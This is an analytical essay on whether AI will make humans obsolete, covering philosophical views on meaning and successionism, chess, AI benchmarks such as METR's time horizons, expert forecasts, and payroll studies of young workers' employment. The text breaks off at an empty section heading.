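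Bengio's question misses Vallor's point, because a brain could be a machine and still do much more than complete tasks. She also objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition is sensible for forecasting wages, but it does harm when people treat it as a definition of intelligence, because playing with a child then no longer counts as intelligent. Her claim that AI is "dark inside" is less secure, since nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness. But her argument doesn't depend on it, because even a conscious machine that did people's jobs better would not make their own lives worth less to them.

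### Meaning without being needed

A person can be worth as much as ever and still have nothing worthwhile to do. John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, takes up this problem in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks losing paid work would be mostly good, provided people had an income, because many jobs are bad for those who do them. He worries more about machines taking over activities outside work. To achieve something, a person must bring it about through their own effort and skill. If an AI system finds a cure for malaria, the scientist who switched it on has not achieved much, even though the cure is worth celebrating.

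Danaher's solution is games, in a broad sense that includes crafts and sports. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Since the difficulty is part of what she wants, a machine that does it for her doesn't help either, and her achievement is safe however good machines become.

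In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people also lose their practical reasons for what they do in their spare time. Someone who runs to stay fit would have less reason to run if a pill had the same effect, and a parent who reads to her children so that they learn would have less reason to do so if a machine taught them better. Bostrom answers that people would still have pleasure, beauty and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, as golfers do, or get them from other people. For example, if a man wants his friend to give the speech at his wedding, a machine can't take the friend's place, even if its speech would be better.

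Both philosophers have to accept a loss. Beating a friend at golf is a smaller achievement than curing malaria, and no set of rules can make it matter as much to anyone else. But few people cure diseases now, so for most people the larger loss would probably be the everyday knowledge that somebody depends on their work.

How badly people take that loss seems to depend on their circumstances. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also poor, and lived in a society that expected men to work. Pensioners with decent incomes often manage well without a job. Marienthal is therefore better evidence about unemployment as people have known it than about a rich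 society in which nobody had to work.

People may also suffer a moral loss that games can't repair. Comment, a Christian magazine, quotes Vallor's argument that people acquire virtues by practising them. If machines take over moral and political reasoning, people get worse at it, which she calls "moral deskilling". An essay in Prospect similarly values learning because it forms a person's character as well as producing answers. Vallor is still hopeful. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that people valued cooking more after the microwave made it unnecessary. But they chose to cook for pleasure when ready meals were cheap and they had money to spend, and neither is certain after a collapse in wages.

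### What happened to chess

Chess is the best-known case of people continuing to do something that machines do better. More people seem to play now than ever, even though a free program on a phone can beat the world champion. Some people had expected the game to lose its appeal when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are dormant, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, machines clearly didn't end interest in chess, and they even made it easier to watch, because broadcasts now show a computer's estimate of who is winning, so amateurs can follow games between grandmasters.

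Professional chess careers survived too, though the world championship pays less than it did in 1990. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played that year's match for $3 million, which is worth about $7 million today. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played the 2024 match for $2.5 million. Players have found other income, such as streaming and a $1.5 million tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh. Most grandmasters still can't live on prizes alone and have to teach, write or do other work, as they did before Deep Blue.

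Some players do lose their sense of purpose. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Other professionals kept playing and learned from the machines. Lee's reaction suggests Danaher's solution works better for people who enjoy the struggle than for those who want to be the best.

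Chess is a weak guide to what will happen to people's livelihoods, because its rules keep machines out. Organisers search players for phones, and websites use software to catch people who consult a program. An accountancy firm has no such rule and gains by letting a machine do the accounts. Chess moves also have no practical use. Spectators pay to see a person find them, which makes professional chess a human-intrinsic good, whereas an accountant's client mostly wants the tax return.

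In chess competitions that allow computers, the human contribution has shrunk. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which people and programs could team up, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Many people cited their victory as evidence that people and machines would work best together. Programs have improved greatly since then, and a human partner now rarely adds much. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game between leading players ends in a draw.

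A whole population could not make a living by performing for fans. Suppose a performer earns $50,000 a year from 10,000 fans who each pay $5. If everybody earned a living like that, the average person would have to be a paying fan of 10,000 performers a year, or about 27 different ones for each day. Chess is good evidence that people can enjoy an activity that machines do better, and that a few can make a career of it, but it is hardly any evidence about how everyone else would support themselves.

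### Successionism

Successionists think something else may be worth more than humans. Moravec called the machines he expected to replace people "the children of our minds", as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The story comes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and is repeated in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. The essay also quotes Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, who says that few people hold such views but that those who do are very influential.

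Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, set out his case that year in an interview with Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world on behalf of humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to people who have augmented themselves with AI, is inevitable. Those are different outcomes, since augmented people might still count as humanity. The first step in his argument is also the easiest to change, because rival states have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous weapons without a world government. Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad. Everyone's death is inevitable, but people still treat the sick. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human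 Nature* argues that as long as people can still refuse, it makes sense to ask what good human extinction would do.

Sutton tries to explain what would be good about AI succeeding humanity. He asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He says people could regard those minds as their offspring and take pride in them. He told Patel that humanity's record is poor and that people shouldn't feel entitled to the future because they were here first. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2026, he says people should embrace this next step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

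The universe has no point of view, so the judgement that designed minds are a higher stage than living ones is Sutton's own, and other people can judge differently. Patel objected that shared ancestry doesn't make a successor good, since nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis, even though they would be human too.

Dan Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, would hand the future only to a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to be in charge instead of them. He asks his guests what such a mind would be like. One of them, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, proposed that the successor should instead be a wiser human civilisation that uses AI as a tool. The research organisation Forethought argues for a middle course, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems that keep revising their values through philosophical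 reflection. It argues that permanently fixing something close to today's human values would probably lose almost all the value the future could hold. People could live comfortably under that arrangement, but they would have chosen to give up their influence.

### The argument from moral status

Successionists' main argument is about whose interests count. They claim that a being matters morally because of what it can experience, whatever it is made of. A machine with experiences like a person's would then matter as much as a person, and favouring people merely because they are human would be prejudice. If machines could have far richer experiences, or if there were vastly more of them, a world of machines might contain much more value than a world of people. Successionists conclude that people should let machines replace them.

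The early part of the argument is plausible. If AI systems could suffer, it would be wrong to use them however their owners liked. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton likewise considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. But equal moral status is a reason against replacing people. If a machine and a person matter equally, nobody may kill either of them to make room for the other. A family doesn't have to give up their house, let alone their lives, because another family would be happier there. To justify replacement, successionists also need the premise that only the total amount of value matters, not who has it. Many moral philosophers reject that premise, and people who accept it could still avoid the conflict by leaving room for both people and machines.

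Nobody knows whether machines can have experiences. Scientists look for sentience in animals using markers, such as tending a wound. Hansen and Olesen, in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, point out that some of these markers help a living thing to keep itself going. If engineers reproduce such a marker in a machine that doesn't maintain itself, it may be weaker evidence of sentience. In the worst case, machines that felt nothing would replace people, and nobody would be left to enjoy the future. A successionist might reply that even a small chance of an enormously better world is worth the risk. That would be a reason to find out first whether machines can have experiences, since waiting only takes time and extinction is permanent.

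The eight billion people now alive also have claims of their own. They have plans, friends and children, while machines that nobody has built yet aren't wronged by not existing. The comparison with offspring counts against the successionists. Children replace their parents because the parents grow old and die, and it would be wrong for a child to hasten their deaths. Yet the Wall Street Journal essay quotes Sutton as saying that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK" for AI to wipe them out. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* presents such views as a secret hope, but Sutton holds his openly and attaches a condition, though he didn't say who would decide whether it had been met.

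*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas are appealing because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and people feel better if they can regard replacement as heroic or inevitable. This may be true of some successionists, but Moravec was cheerful about the end of humanity decades before most people worried about it.

Consent is probably the hardest problem for successionists. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That standard rules out almost every way AI could replace humanity soon. A majority can't consent on behalf of a minority that wants to live, and the staff of a few AI companies can't consent for everyone. Sutton also remarked that most people have little influence over what happens, even over who controls nuclear weapons. If so, that is a reason to give them more say before anyone makes an irreversible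 decision. People could individually choose to merge with machines or have no children, but a succession that depended on such choices would take generations, and anyone could opt out.

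## Evidence on whether machines can do whole jobs

How soon human obsolescence could matter depends largely on whether machines can do whole jobs, including the parts that are hard to test. The most direct test would be to give an AI system someone's job for a year, then ask the employer whether they wanted the person back. Researchers mostly run cheaper tests, on tasks that take minutes or hours and that a computer can mark. The best models now get nearly full marks on some of the hardest of these, but they do much worse on work that a colleague or client has to judge.

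### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress. It is the length of tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because AI agents seemed to fail mainly at stringing many steps together, and less often because they lacked the knowledge for a single step.

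METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of five years' experience to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve can be written as:

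chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 had roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, and it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, the curve falls slowly enough that a system with a long 50 per cent horizon can be unreliable on quite short tasks.

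At a model's 50 per cent horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the first third in advance could safely delegate those tasks.

The horizon has grown very fast. The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with a larger set of tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles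 every 3.6 months. The two figures are roughly consistent, since going from one hour to forty takes a little over five doublings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra came out 18 months apart, which is about three and a half months per doubling.

The longest horizons are the least reliable. Before the update, METR warned that it could not trust any value above 16 hours. Most of its tasks were shorter than that, so the estimate for a strong model depended on a handful of long tasks and the few people who had finished them. METR also counts only successful human attempts. If three programmers try a task and only the fastest finishes, the task looks shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ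 from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

The rate of growth is better established than the level. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, though he couldn't test how the result would change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

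But each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive than it looked at the time, and the later part more impressive.

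METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI could do any job with an eight-hour day. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, and someone who already knows the project would be much faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and they have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and also did worse when people assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

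### Mathematics and puzzles

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians write the problems, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98 per cent, which is 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all its FrontierMath problems and had fixed or removed the faulty problems. The result is strong evidence that machines can solve hard problems once somebody has stated them precisely. The test doesn't cover deciding which problems are worth solving, which is also part of a mathematician's job.

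ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. The system plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim, and it scores higher for using fewer moves. No model scored even 1 per cent when the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software set-up, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains during a long game.

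The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with rival models. The higher figure is arguably the right one for judging what machines can do, since an employer would also use whatever software worked best. But software that helps so much with these puzzles might not help as much with other tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than people did. It also reports the foundation's view that a top score doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect.

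An older test in the same series, ARC-AGI-2, shows how quickly an apparent limit can disappear. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues noted that the best AI score was 16 per cent, against a human average of 62 per cent, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. They concluded that machines might need many orders of magnitude more compute to overtake people on such tasks, which "could greatly postpone AGI". In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent at about 96 cents a task, less than half the cost per task of the 16 per cent score.

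This refutes the forecast for ARC-AGI-2 and shows that a low score doesn't reliably indicate how much compute a task requires. It doesn't refute the wider argument that some work will cost more to do with machines than with people. The 96 cents covers running the model but not training it, and companies had good reason to train their models on puzzles of this kind. The result also doesn't affect the other obstacles that Thompson and colleagues described, such as slower improvement in chips.

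### Tests that resemble paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests AI models on producing office work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in about 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since built an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2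 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, from animation and architecture to data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

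These agents are now several generations old, so the 2.5 per cent figure is out of date. But models of the same period scored nearly 50 per cent on GDPval, and the gap comes mostly from how the two tests work. In GDPval, the model receives the background files and has to produce one document. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and a single corrupt file could make the whole delivery useless. The same technology could therefore seem close to replacing professionals or almost useless to a client, depending on which work the researchers chose.

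OSWorld tests whether AI can operate ordinary programs through a screen, mouse and keyboard, a skill that nearly every office job needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Astra is much faster, but a clerk who failed at more than a quarter of such tasks would probably be dismissed.

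Some newer tests measure reliability more directly. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, so the result is compatible with a system that is usually right, although an analyst's manager would still need to check its figures.

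Progress is also rapid in unpaid work. OpenAI had about 100 users write down everyday tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and say what a good answer would contain. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports a score of 80 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, which is nine months older. OpenAI created the test and scored its own models on it. The test covers the planning involved in care and housework, but not the lifting, feeding or cleaning.

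### Agents in real workplaces

The best evidence on whole jobs comes from work that people needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

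These averages combine very different success rates for parts of the same job. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35 per cent at starting it, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents did better at communication (69 per cent) than at building research infrastructure (43 per cent), and that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher who does all these tasks could hand over some but would have to keep the rest.

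A model with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks thus fails more than half the time on a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two to four hours. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap makes METR's chart a bad guide to the real world. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's data put this 80 per cent horizon 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools.

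Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. A task that takes an outsider ten hours may take someone who knows the code one hour, and Naam grants that this could account for a factor of up to ten. He thinks the rest of the gap is real and growing. But success rates on real tasks are hard to compare over time because researchers choose what to delegate. As agents improve, they probably give them harder problems, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

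Epoch also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Language models ought to do best at desk-based research like Epoch's, though the result isn't evidence about jobs such as nursing or bookkeeping.

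Agents seem weakest at deciding what is worth doing and judging the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please, but programming was evidently not what held the agents back.

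For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trial-and-error training behind the gains in programming and mathematics is harder to use when nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good. Even so, METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models' judgement is improving too, from a lower starting point, and METR expects that it will remain difficult to tell how fast.

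### What experts forecast

Experts disagree by decades about when machines will do everything people do, and some of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, in which the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The researchers who answered a similar question about occupations gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

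The 69-year gap makes little sense if a job is a bundle of tasks, because machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. Few researchers contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. The most likely explanation is that the two questions made people think of different kinds of work. People who read about "tasks" may have thought of things like translating a text or writing a program. People asked about occupations had first been asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and were asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

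Smaller changes of wording also affect the answers. People give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain probability. The answers also change between surveys. A year earlier, the same survey had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Because the forecast for occupations moved 48 years in one year, it is weak evidence about the date, though both forecasts became earlier as benchmark results improved.

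The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

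The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived must be later than 2050. It would be the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), but the panel's answers don't include that year. The institute thinks recent results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

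A few well-known forecasters now expect much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, who thinks an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that AI had helped roughly double the company's pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that others are overreacting.

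These forecasts conflict less with the panel's 2050 date than they appear to. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz mostly forecast the automation of AI research, which is one occupation with plentiful data and many results that a computer can check. The panel forecast when machines would outdo excellent professionals in every desk job. Both could be right if automated research led only slowly to machines that outdo excellent lawyers and managers. If it led there quickly, as Good's argument implies, the panel's date would be decades too late.

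### Results that would separate the views

More high scores on short tasks would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides already expect them. Marcus expects impressive demonstrations from systems that still need supervision, and Naam accepts that benchmark scores will keep rising. They disagree with Kokotajlo about long, unsupervised work. If Kokotajlo is right, the success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks should climb from 35 per cent to nearly 100 within about a year, and agents should then manage projects that last weeks. If METR's horizon reaches several months while the success rate on OpenAI's tasks stays near 50 per cent, Naam will have been right that the chart measures the wrong thing.

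A convincing test would give AI systems whole jobs for several months, for example keeping the accounts of a few hundred small firms. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the occupations beforehand, without favoring those where a computer can easily check the work. The testers would record how often a person had to step in, how serious the mistakes were, and whether the clients stayed. Because human bookkeepers also make mistakes, the testers would need a group of them for comparison.

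Such a test has to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, testers need to see it complete about 3,000 in a row without one. Even a perfect score on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index would not rule out a failure rate of just over 1 per cent. That rate might be acceptable in animation, but a pharmacist who fills 200 prescriptions a day would make more than two serious errors daily, on average.

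Physical work needs separate tests. If a robot did a cleaner's or an electrician's job for months, in unfamiliar buildings and without remote control, that would count heavily against LeCun's view if the robot ran on a language model. It would count against Landgrebe and Smith's view whatever the robot ran on, because situations that nobody prepared it for keep arising in ordinary homes. A failure would be weaker evidence, since it would apply only to the machines tested, and AI systems can improve quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, for example, rose from 16 to 77 per cent in seven months.

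## Evidence from employment, wages and adoption

American payroll records up to the middle of 2026 show no broad loss of jobs, which is evidence that AI is not yet replacing people on a large scale. They also show that firms have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of office work that AI does best. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

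In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline figure of 19 per cent compares the two:

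1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. This gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer people rather than from dismissals, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Basic pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Two details point to AI as a cause of the decline. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, though a general slump in those occupations should have hurt them too. The decline also occurs mainly where people hand over whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

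But the comparison is between occupations, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues couldn't see whether any particular firm used AI. They say they haven't estimated a causal effect, and they report several results that weaken the case. The most damaging is that the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of its effect.

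The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 need another explanation. The size of the gap is uncertain too. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a Census Bureau survey, although the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services.

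Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI explanation is flawed. One rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll estimate. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work.

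### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when everyone works from home, so a firm that goes remote may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

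Lambert and Schindler used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in hiring between more and less exposed occupations over the same period. Considered separately, a large difference in exposure to AI and an equally large difference in exposure to remote work each predict that the junior share of new hires will be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they include both in one calculation, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

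The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the same occupations tend to rank high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, with a correlation of 0.77. The evidence has to come from exceptions such as family therapists, who can work remotely but have relatively little exposure to AI, and bank tellers and receptionists, who are highly exposed but can't easily work from home. In the ADP payroll records, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even where remote work was impractical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an AI effect. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and defined "junior" by position, while the payroll study used age.

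The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. AI can't have caused that part of the decline. It could still have caused some of what followed, and the gap in the payroll records has kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

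Two American studies suggest that remote work has harmed people entering the job market more than AI has. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

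### Graduates who find other work

Studies of unemployment also find smaller effects than the payroll study. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites Fairlie and Wu (2026), who found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, this suggests a cause that affects all young people.

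These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Suppose a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a café. She isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's comparison would miss her, but her absence from programming adds to the 19 per cent. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures showing that 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning that they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. But many graduates were underemployed long before ChatGPT, so the 42 per cent doesn't measure AI's effect.

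Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a decline among young workers in exposed Swedish occupations. In Germany, the link between exposure and decline is not statistically significant after allowing for remote work and the recession. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

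Rost and Stephany ran their own experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told some managers that the tasks were standardised, and others that the tasks were complex, requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. They assigned these descriptions at random, so the descriptions should explain any difference in the answers. Managers who read about complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee.

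This helps explain why juniors might suffer first, since firms often give them the standardised work. The finding is based on what managers say, though, and they may act differently when they have a budget to meet. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people over the next two years, but by less than their hiring of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase in hiring of experienced people, on the theory that firms would need more experts to direct and check AI.

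### More code, but fewer finished products

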